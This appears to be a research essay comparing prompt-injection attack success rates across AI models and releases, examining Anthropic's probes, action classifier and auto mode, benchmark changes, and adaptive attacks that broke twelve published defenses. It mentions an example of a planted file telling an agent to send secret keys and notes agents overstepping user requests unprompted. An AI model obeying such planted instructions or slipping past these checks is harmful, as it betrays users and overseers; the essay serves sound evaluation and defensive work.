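The comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro favors the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on the older one. But this selection can't explain the whole drop in success rate. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates on the remaining attacks would be about 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% for Gemini 3 Pro.

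Some of the steep rise for Flash-Lite is probably due to stronger attacks. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite include 20 attacks that the researchers didn't run on its predecessor, and those attacks were more effective than average against several other models.

In four more pairs, the newer model is also from a smaller or cheaper tier, so the effects of age and size are hard to separate. In the Agent Red Teaming competition, the rate rose from 5.89% for Llama 3.1 405B to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. In *INFUSE*, it rose from 22.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, but fell from 20.9% for Qwen2.5 14B to 10.4% for Qwen3 4B. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a lower rate than Nova 1 Premier in the competition for indirect attacks. That competition also included GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 joined halfway through, so the two didn't face the same scenarios.

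### Capability is a weak guide

More capable models were slightly harder to hijack in these tests, but the relationship is too weak to be useful. Dziemian and colleagues compared success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. *INFUSE* found −0.28 with a different test of knowledge and reasoning. Even if they are real, correlations of this size would account for only about a tenth of the variation between models.

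Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% of those on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its vulnerability more than its capability does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports no uniform link between capability and vulnerability, and recommends comparative tests so users can find out which models are riskier.

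In AgentDojo's 2024 results, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often against weaker models, apparently because those models couldn't carry out the attacker's task. Most models in the later competitions could, so extra capability no longer added much risk of this kind, and training to resist attacks can make a bigger difference.

### How independent is this evidence?

Neither competition was fully independent of the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the Agent Red Teaming competition. Anthropic proposed the later one and advised on its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan, which ran both competitions, also sells security services and supplies Anthropic with the automated attacker Shade.

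The UK AI Security Institute sponsored both competitions, and it and CAISI provided some outside scrutiny by giving feedback on the scoring and scenarios of the later one. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder for them to favor or target a particular company.

At developers' request, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models in its results from the Agent Red Teaming competition. Google and Amazon both had models in the competition, but none of the 15 named models were theirs, so readers can't use the results to check whether either company's models were improving.

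Developers receive the attacks, which is a more serious problem. Gray Swan gave the sponsoring companies the full data from the Agent Red Teaming competition so they could build tests and measure their next models' safeguards, but the companies could also train on it. In spring 2025, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten attacks from the benchmark. In November, Anthropic reported a 33.6% attack success rate within ten attempts for Opus 4.5. Even if the scoring was the same, familiarity with the attacks could explain some of that difference, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence of progress.

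For the later competition, Gray Swan gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, but not those on its competitors' models. Of the 2,679 attacks in the original IPI benchmark, 1,294 fall into these two groups for Anthropic and 1,229 for OpenAI. Each company could have received almost half of the benchmark before testing its next model on it. This doesn't mean that either company trained on those attacks, but a low score on them is weaker evidence than a low score on attacks the company had never seen.

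CAISI's HijackEval is private, which avoids this problem but also prevents outsiders from checking it. CAISI also has a political role. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement of its DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI's favorable findings on GLM-5.2 are some evidence that it doesn't only report results that support that message.

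*INFUSE* came out months after GPT-5.4, so the fall it measured in attack success from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is harder to attribute to training on the test. The success rate fell by about half according to the judge and by a quarter according to the fixed checks. OpenAI's own tests covered a similar period, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and showed a fall of more than 99% against known attacks on connectors but 47% against stronger attacks on search and function-calling. The *INFUSE* results are much closer to the 47%.

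## How much of the fall comes from safeguards around the model

Most of the improvement Anthropic reported for its browser agent in November 2025 came from new safeguards, but those safeguards later proved almost useless against stronger attacks. By mid-2026 both the models and the safeguards were much better, and either alone could stop most of the attacks in Anthropic's browser test. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, because it publishes rates for the same model with safeguards on and off.

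### Four layers of protection

The first layer is the model's own training. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company keeps a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models. If the training works, the model ignores the planted instruction and carries on with the user's task.

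The second layer is a set of prompt injection probes that scan content before the model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a probe flags something, it adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The probe doesn't delete the text or stop the agent, so it helps only if the model follows the warning.

The third layer is a classifier that checks what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code, this is another language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the content the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Suppose a planted file tells the agent to send secret keys to an outside address for "validation." The classifier can block this action without seeing the file, because the user's request doesn't mention sending keys. The agent then looks for a safer way to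 proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The fourth layer is the user, who can approve or reject each action. This is weak protection because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, with a rate of about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

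The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Why it matters whether the layers fail independently

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through and the second layer adds nothing. In general,

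$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

The last term matters most, but developers rarely publish it. They usually report how often a layer misses attacks overall, rather than how often it misses attacks that already got past another layer.

Anthropic's study of permission requests is an exception, because the testers and auto mode faced the same commands. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous ones. The testers rejected six of those 116, but would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to recognize as dangerous. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

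Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers fail independently because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. The design gives this claim some support, since text that fools the model never reaches the classifier and so can't fool it directly.

But safeguards that work at different points can still fail together. Anthropic uses its attack library to improve both its models and its safeguards, so an attack unlike anything in the library could get past several layers at once. An attack can also make the harmful step look like part of the user's task. In Willison's example, a software package's instructions present a malicious download as a normal step in running its tests, so the instruction doesn't look like an injection and the action fits what the user asked for.

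To test whether the probes and the classifier work independently, we would need success rates for the same attacks with no safeguards, with probes only, with the classifier only, and with both. Anthropic's system cards don't report all four for any surface. They report the rates with no safeguards and with probes only for coding and computer use, and the rates with no safeguards and with both for the browser.

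### Splitting the November 2025 fall

The November 2025 browser test by Anthropic is well suited to separating the model from the safeguards, because it also covered the four models with the safeguards from the Chrome extension's original launch and with improved ones:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
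| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

A user who went from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the new ones would have seen the attack success rate fall from 10.7% to 1.4%, a factor of about 7.6. Changing only the model lowers the rate to 7.6%, a factor of 1.4. Adding the new safeguards then lowers it to 1.4%, a factor of 5.4.

Applying the changes in the opposite order gives about the same factors. The new safeguards cut Sonnet 4's rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, a factor of about 5.4, and switching to Opus 4.5 then cuts it to 1.4%, a factor of about 1.4. In either order, the safeguards lowered the rate much more than the change of model did. With the new safeguards, even Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four models, had less than a third of Opus 4.5's rate under the old ones.

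The order of the changes matters a lot if we count percentage points instead. The model accounts for 3.1 points of the 9.3-point drop, or a third, if it changes first. It accounts for only 0.6 points if it changes after the safeguards, because they leave few successful attacks for a better model to prevent. A statement such as "a third of the drop came from the model" is meaningless unless it gives the order.

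Factors can also depend on whether the model or the safeguards change first. The order makes little difference here because the new safeguards improved on the old ones by about the same factor for both models. If we start instead from Sonnet 4 with no safeguards, the model contributes a factor of 1.7 when it changes first and 1.4 when it changes second.

A later test casts doubt on the large contribution of the safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic retested Opus 4.5 with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The safeguards therefore prevented about a twentieth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with more than four-fifths on the older test.

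The two tests also differed in their grading and in whether the model used thinking, but those differences affected the rates with and without safeguards alike, so the attacks are a more likely explanation. The November attacker combined techniques that Anthropic already knew were effective, and Anthropic's detectors had probably learned to recognize many of them. The 5.4-fold improvement was real for those attacks but didn't carry over to better ones.

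### Probes and auto mode in 2026

Anthropic's later safeguards worked much better, at least in the browser. In July 2026, Anthropic tested probes alone in coding and computer use, and full auto mode in the browser. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded, without and then with safeguards. All the models used thinking.

| Model | Coding, with probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
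|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |

In coding, the probes cut the success rate to roughly a third for every model except Mythos 5. Attackers breached 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 without probes and four with them. For Mythos 5, the number of breached scenarios rose from eight to 11. The rise is probably due to chance, since Anthropic ran the two tests separately and each produced only about 35 successes.

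Probes helped less in computer use, where they cut attack success rates by about half at most. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in eight of 14 scenarios with probes, compared with seven without. In September, Anthropic found that probes made no difference in computer use for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, although attacks on either model succeeded so rarely that there was little left to prevent. Anthropic doesn't explain why probes help less in computer use, but they may have more trouble recognizing instructions in screenshots than in text.

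Auto mode had a far larger effect in the browser, where it cut attack success rates for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 from about 30% to almost zero. In the September browser test with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

The action classifier probably caused most of the fall, since probes had only a modest effect on the other surfaces. But probes may work better on web pages than on code or desktop screenshots, and we can't be sure without a browser test of probes alone.

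In these results, the share of the fall credited to safeguards also depends on which change is counted first. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards to zero for Opus 5 in auto mode. If the model changes first, it removes 27.8 points and auto mode removes 3.7. If auto mode is added first, it removes 31.4 points and the model removes less than a tenth of a point. Using ratios instead of points doesn't help, because it would require dividing by zero. No single percentage can divide the credit, because the better model and auto mode each stop most of these attacks on their own.

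The August tests of Claude in Chrome make the model's contribution easier to judge. Without safeguards such as probes and classifiers, the attack success rate on the newer test fell 4.6-fold, from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. On the older test, which Anthropic developed for the Chrome pilot, no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 even without safeguards. The models may have trained on similar attacks, so this doesn't show that they resist new ones equally well.

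With both probes and the classifier, no attack on the newer test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

A low rate with safeguards on can also come almost entirely from the model. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Anthropic reports that with auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% even without safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without safeguards, so auto mode had only about two successful attacks to stop.

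The same test gives better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's automatic check on actions. The check stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the current rate could be different.

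### What zero can mean

Zero successes in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If attackers could breach a share *p* of all scenarios like those in the test, the chance of seeing no breach in 129 of them would be $(1-p)^{129}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%.$$

At 95% confidence, the true scenario-level rate with ten attempts per scenario could be as high as about 2.3%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 2.7% for the 110 scenarios in the September browser test and 4.1% for Trajectory Labs' 72. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives approximately the same results.

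Using all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would lower the limit to 0.23%, but would wrongly treat the ten attempts in each scenario as independent.

With auto mode, attacks succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in none against Opus 5. This difference may be due to chance, since one success in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. The auto-mode results therefore can't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 in the finished product, even though Opus 5 was far more resistant without safeguards.

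These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The attacks in the September browser test came from tests against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic doesn't say that anyone adapted them to get past auto mode, as a real attacker would try to do. In late August, Willison (2026) described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time. That result is compatible with zero successes in Anthropic's test, which didn't include his attack.

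The classifier also misses some attacks. The safety organization Apollo Research looked for these gaps by inserting synthetic attacks into coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier. Apollo had withheld some attacks from Anthropic, and the new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had seen. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard, and not all of them involved prompt injection, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

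### What safeguards cost and who gets them

A classifier that blocks more dangerous actions usually blocks more harmless ones too. Claude Code's classifier starts with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and then reasons at length about whatever that check has flagged. Anthropic measured what this second step gains and loses:

| Error | Quick check only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
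| Simulated data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request missed | 6.6% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted roughly three times as many misses to eliminate most false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions on a long job will be mistakenly blocked about four times. Each block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent can look for another way to do the job. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, all involving agents that overstepped on their own, without an attacker.

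Error rates can be much higher when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 prompts that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions and allowed 81.0% of unacceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the misses were edits to files inside the user's project, which Claude Code allows without calling the classifier, partly to avoid delays. The tests contained no prompt injection, so the 81.0% isn't an attack success rate, but a hijacked agent could also make harmful changes through unchecked edits.

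Users don't all get the same safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. It was still optional for enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through the API or another company's cloud service, though Anthropic planned to make it their default later. Developers who build their own agents may have to supply their own check on actions.

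The rates without safeguards don't describe every other user either, because Claude Cowork always runs probes, even with auto mode off. The browser attack success rate for Opus 5 in Cowork without auto mode should be between zero and 3.70% on the July test, but Anthropic's card doesn't report it.

The rate with safeguards is the one that matters to users, because they use the whole product and it makes no difference to them which layer stops an attack. But attackers can adapt to the whole product, so the test should let them do so. A weaker test can understate the risk. With the November 2025 safeguards, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.4% against known techniques and 16.7% against the red-teamers' attacks.

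## Checking whether the test changed between releases

A published rate can rise or fall because the test changed, even if the model stayed the same. The quickest check is to look for a model that appears in both documents being compared. If that model's rate differs between them, other models' rates can't safely be compared across the two documents either.

This check is possible for three models that Anthropic tested for its June and July 2026 system cards and reported on again in September. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 count as one model because they differ only in their safeguards against misuse. Each cell shows the rate first reported and then the September rate, both without safeguards against prompt injection. The IPI column shows the rate of success within 15 attempts, and the other columns show the success rate across all attempts.

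| Model | IPI benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.0% → 4.8% | 0.56% → 2.68% | 0.54% → 0.18% | 3.70% → 2.09% |
| Opus 5, labeled "without thinking" | – | 0.41% → 3.61% | 0.39% → 3.57% | – |
| Mythos 5, then Fable 5, with thinking | 2.6% → 6.5% | 0.45% → 9.70% | 0.82% → 2.50% | 29.7% → 6.04% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | – | 0.31% → 0.3% | 2.25% → 2.25% | 0.93% → 0.28% |
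| Sonnet 5, labeled "without thinking" | – | 0.29% → 0.15% | 6.04% → 4.86% | – |

Almost every rate changed. The coding rate for Mythos 5 rose more than 20-fold when the model reappeared as Fable 5, while its browser rate fell to a fifth of its earlier value. The two rates that stayed the same were both for Sonnet 5 with thinking. The number of scenarios breached also stayed the same in both cases, so Anthropic may have reprinted old results instead of running those tests again.

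Anthropic disclosed the reasons for most of these changes, including an error that Gray Swan found in its own runs. A developer that publishes less could have the same problems without any outsider noticing.

### New scenarios and attacks

Between July and September, the IPI benchmark gained nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks. Over the same period, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for a single attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% within 15 attempts.

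The larger test was probably harder. If Opus 5 did as well as before on the original 28 scenarios, and every scenario counts equally, the nine new ones must have had an average rate of about 13.5% to bring the overall figure to 4.8%. That is nearly seven times the old average. (The real split could be different, since some of the new attacks may belong to old scenarios.)

Fallback was also active in September, but it doesn't seem to have caused the rise. For Fable 5, attacks succeeded 1.13% of the time when the older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on a larger version of the benchmark. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 20.0% for it in July, and OpenAI later published 27.0%.

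Comparing rates across the two versions of the test can hide progress. From Opus 4.8 on the July version (5.5%) to Opus 5 on the September version, the rate appears to fall by only 13%. When both models were tested on the July version, it fell by 64%. Similarly, the rate appears to halve from Opus 5 on the July version to Fable 5.1 on the September version (1.0%), but it fell by almost four-fifths when both were tested on the September version.

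The browser test shrank from 129 environments to 110, and all three models did better on the smaller version. Removing environments can't explain the whole improvement. In July, attackers breached Mythos 5 in 71 environments. Even if all 19 removed environments were among those 71, 52 would have remained, yet in September attackers breached Fable 5 in only 18. Fallback is also an unlikely explanation, because Opus 4.8, the older model that usually took over, was about as vulnerable as Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic must have changed something else, such as the attacks or the software that runs the agent, but its description of the September test doesn't identify the change.

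No single correction factor would convert July browser rates into September ones, because the rate fell by a factor of 1.8 for Opus 5, 3.3 for Sonnet 5 and 4.9 for Mythos 5. The order of the three models stayed the same, but the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 shrank from eightfold to less than threefold.

Anthropic had already made the browser test harder earlier in the year. Anthropic explains in its June card for Mythos 5 that it periodically adds more complex environments and stronger attacks once its models resist the old ones. On the earlier version, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 1 of 148 cases without safeguards, but on the June version they breached the same model in 19 of 129 environments.

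The harder test explains only part of the gap between that first result and the 71 environments in which attackers breached Mythos 5. On the June version, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview, so the newer model was also more vulnerable. A reader who had only the first result for Mythos Preview couldn't have separated the two causes.

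Some changes in a test's description make no difference to its results. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic defined the browser rate as the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model saw. In its card for Sonnet 5, from the same month, Anthropic said the environments were chosen so that the model always sees the attack. Models that appear in both cards have the same rates in each.

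### A mislabeled setting

Gray Swan's mislabeled runs of the Claude 5 models used thinking when they weren't supposed to because a default had changed. Anthropic had set its API, the interface developers' programs use to call its models, so that the newest models would think unless told not to, and the affected runs had left the setting blank.

In the July computer-use results for Opus 5, thinking appeared to make almost no difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts with thinking and 0.39% supposedly without it. In September, the rates were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without, about a 20-fold gap. The runs labeled "without thinking" went from 11 successes in 2,800 attempts in July to 100 in September, and from one breached scenario to four. A company that relied on the July table and turned thinking off to save money would have made its agent much easier to hijack.

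The correction was introduced together with fallback, so the rise from 0.39% to 3.57% could reflect both. Thinking is probably the main cause, because the runs with thinking also had fallback and their rate fell. Opus 4.8 had a computer-use rate of 6.21% without thinking, so for fallback alone to raise the overall rate to 3.57%, Opus 4.8 would have had to answer more than half of the requests. Anthropic doesn't report the share of requests that fell back for Opus 5, but it was 10% for Fable 5.1 on the same surface.

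Sonnet 5's coding result is a cleaner measurement because the model had no fallback there. The attack success rate fell from 0.29% to 0.15% once thinking was really off, or from about 23 successes in 8,000 attempts to about 12. Turning thinking off evidently didn't make Sonnet 5 easier to hijack in that test, so the error hid almost no effect there, although it hid a large one elsewhere.

In the July computer-use results for Sonnet 5, the runs with thinking had an attack success rate of 2.25% and the mislabeled runs had 6.04%, even though the model could think in both. Anthropic describes the mislabeled runs as using adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much it reasons, so it may have reasoned less in them. The difference could also be due to chance, since the test has only 14 scenarios.

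The rates for Opus 5 with thinking also suggest how much results on a small test can change. Its computer-use rate fell by two-thirds between July and September, but all the successes in both months came from one scenario, where attackers succeeded 15 times in 200 attempts in July and five times in September.

### When another model answers

In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, whose classifiers can block a request or send it to an older model. Anthropic said that testing Fable 5 would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response." In September, it tested the Fable models with those classifiers on. It said it did this because it had tightened its security requirements for outside testers as its models became more capable, and because the results would now match what users get.

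Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different things, and the change had a large effect on the coding results. The attack success rate for Opus 5 with thinking rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of breached scenarios rose from 13 to 27 out of 40. Before the change, Opus 4.8 had served 57% of the valid responses.

Fallback is enough to explain the rise, without assuming that Opus 5 had become weaker. If Opus 5 still had a rate of 0.56% on the 43% of responses it gave itself, attacks would have to succeed about 4.3% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered to bring the overall rate to 2.68%. Opus 4.8's rate on its own in July was higher than that, at 7.03%.

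For Fable 5.1, the older model's share was 95%, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But those requests aren't a random sample. The classifier that triggers most fallbacks checks for signs of cyberattacks, so it may have diverted the requests with the most aggressive injections and left Fable 5.1 with milder ones. If so, the zero success rate makes the model look better than it would in a test without fallback. The only way to find out is to run Fable 5.1 on the same scenarios with the classifiers off, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5 in June.

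Fallback distorts results on some surfaces much more than others. In the IPI benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to the older Opus 4.8, compared with less than 10% in computer use and tool use. The September computer-use results are therefore better evidence than the coding results of whether the model itself improved. For someone choosing a coding agent, the coding results are more useful because they include fallback, and users whose requests go to Opus 4.8 get that model's resistance.

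The safeguards used for a column headed "with safeguards" can also change between releases. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reported a 6.5% success rate for browser attacks on the model with the safeguards then in use, and 0% with an updated set. The "with safeguards" column in the Sonnet 5 card gives only the results with the updated set. Comparing the two columns by their headings would suggest that Mythos 5 had gone from 25 breached environments to none within a month, and Sonnet 4.6 from 60 to seven. Anthropic explains the switch in a footnote.

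### Where the attacks came from

A set of attacks that worked on an old model will usually make the next model look better, even if it isn't. Suppose 10% of all possible attacks work on each of two models, and half of the attacks that work on one also work on the other. A tester collects 100 attacks that worked on the old model and runs them on the new one. About 50 succeed, so the new model seems twice as resistant, although the two are equally easy to attack.

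Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its coding test. Shade's attacks succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking and 0.31% against its successor, Sonnet 5, a roughly 40-fold drop. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement but noted beneath the table that the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was not directly comparable, because Gray Swan had used that model, among others, to train Shade.

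A separate test suggests that the improvement was mostly real. For one week, Gray Swan paid expert red-teamers for successful attacks on several models in 11 new scenarios, without revealing which model was which. In coding, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Sonnet 5. The attackers in this test could work on both models directly. But only four of the scenarios involved coding, so the exact size of the roughly 30-fold gap is unreliable.

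The same contest gives more reason to doubt the gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Shade's attack success rate in coding was 23 times as high against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. In the contest, the coding rate was about four times as high, and the two models tied at 0.19% across all three surfaces. Shade's attacks may have been better suited to Opus 4.8. The contest rules could also have narrowed the gap, because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which limits the rate for a more vulnerable model.

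The browser attacks, which came from tests against Opus 4.7, may have the same bias. Anthropic called the test adaptive in July but dropped that word in September, when it disclosed where the attacks came from. The September wording better fits attacks developed against one model and reused on others. Neither card gives a success rate for Opus 4.7, so we can't tell how much less effective the attacks are against other models. As long as Anthropic keeps using these attacks, future models may look more resistant partly because they have less in common with Opus 4.7.

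Competitions create the opposite bias, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models taking part, which makes those models look worse than others. Anthropic marked the IPI results for such models as not directly comparable in June and stopped reporting them in September.

Removing some older models from the results makes comparisons between the remaining models fairer. It also let Gray Swan use more attacks, apparently because it can use a competition's attacks only if none of the models in the results was a target in that competition. But readers would need the older models to follow the rate over a longer period.

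### Retired benchmarks

Anthropic dropped the Agent Red Teaming benchmark in July 2026 because its models had scored close to the best possible result for several releases. In June, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. When attackers had 100 attempts, they succeeded 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% of the time, respectively. The test had only 19 scenarios, so the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 was about one scenario.

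Before dropping the benchmark, Anthropic reported it once alongside its replacement, the IPI benchmark, in the card for Sonnet 5. This overlap lets readers check whether the two tests agree. They did on the card's most important comparison, with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 about equally resistant on both.

The retired benchmark also comes closest to allowing a comparison between 2025 and 2026. Within 100 attempts, indirect attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5 in June 2026. If the test stayed the same, the rate fell by about 70% in seven months. Anthropic kept reporting the benchmark partly for consistency with its earlier cards. But it says the attacks come from a platform where red-teamers continually refine their methods, so the set of attacks may have changed. Developers' familiarity with the attacks may also explain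 some of the fall.

Long series of attack success rates are distorted because developers tend to drop a test when the rate nears zero and replace it with one that their models still fail. A chart of the main figure from each release would fall, jump when a new test arrived and fall again, and the jumps would look like setbacks even if every model was better than the last. Plotting each test separately avoids this, but then the lines tend to end near zero, and the chart can't show how far the models still are from resisting attacks in general.

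A test with success rates near zero can still show when a model gets worse. In Shade's coding test, none of the 8,000 attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview. Against the later Mythos 5, about 36 succeeded, across eight scenarios. Anthropic called this a regression and said it was investigating. It might not have noticed if it had retired the test after the perfect score, which is a good reason to keep running old tests even when they no longer suit the headline results.

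A series can also have gaps for reasons unrelated to the results. The paid contest that included Sonnet 5 did not include Mythos 5 or Fable 5, because Anthropic had withdrawn them after a US government export control directive. Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

### A test that stayed the same

The series for computer use is longer than those for the other surfaces. Anthropic states in the Mythos 5 card that it used the same attacker as in the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cards. The Mythos 5 card's rates for Sonnet 4.6 (12.0%) and Mythos Preview (0.43%) also match those published in the spring, which included a rate of 17.8% for Opus 4.6.

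These matching figures let readers compare the spring results with those from July. With thinking on, the rate fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5, a 33-fold drop in about five months. Anthropic may have copied the older figures instead of repeating the runs, in which case the match shows only that it considered the old and new results comparable. The test is also small, but the drop is much better evidence that the models improved than the unconnected browser tests of November 2025 and July 2026.

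An unchanged test could still become less informative if newer models behave more safely when they suspect they are being tested. Whether this happens with prompt injection is an open question, and it matters more as suspicion becomes common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that signs of suspicion rose from 32% of behavioral audit transcripts for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, while Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this suspicion affected behavior.

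## Retesting the models with stronger attackers

A retest keeps the model and scenarios the same and changes only the attacker. If the success rate jumps, the earlier low rate was due more to a weak attacker than to a resistant model. In an early example from January 2025, CAISI retested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new attacks, which raised the rate from 11% to 81%. Later retests started from much lower rates and produced bigger jumps. In September 2026, a better-trained attacker raised the attempt-level rate for Opus 5 in coding from 2.68% to 90.93%.

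### Twelve defenses, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued for this kind of test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later presented the paper at USENIX Security, an academic computer security conference.

Nasr and colleagues draw on older research into image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. Researchers kept publishing defenses that others then broke with variants of known attacks. They learned to test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power, the usual assumption in cryptography. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers working on language models had stopped testing this way. Most papers either reran a fixed set of old attacks or used a generic attack program that had little computing power and wasn't adapted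 to the defense.

The researchers attacked 12 published defenses. Each type of attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked, and used the best ones to write the next batch. One version used the model's gradients to choose words. Another trained a language model through reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a third had a language model mutate promising texts, as in a genetic algorithm. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring.

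Ten of the defenses target prompt injection:

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
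| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors that scan text for injections | Over 90% each |
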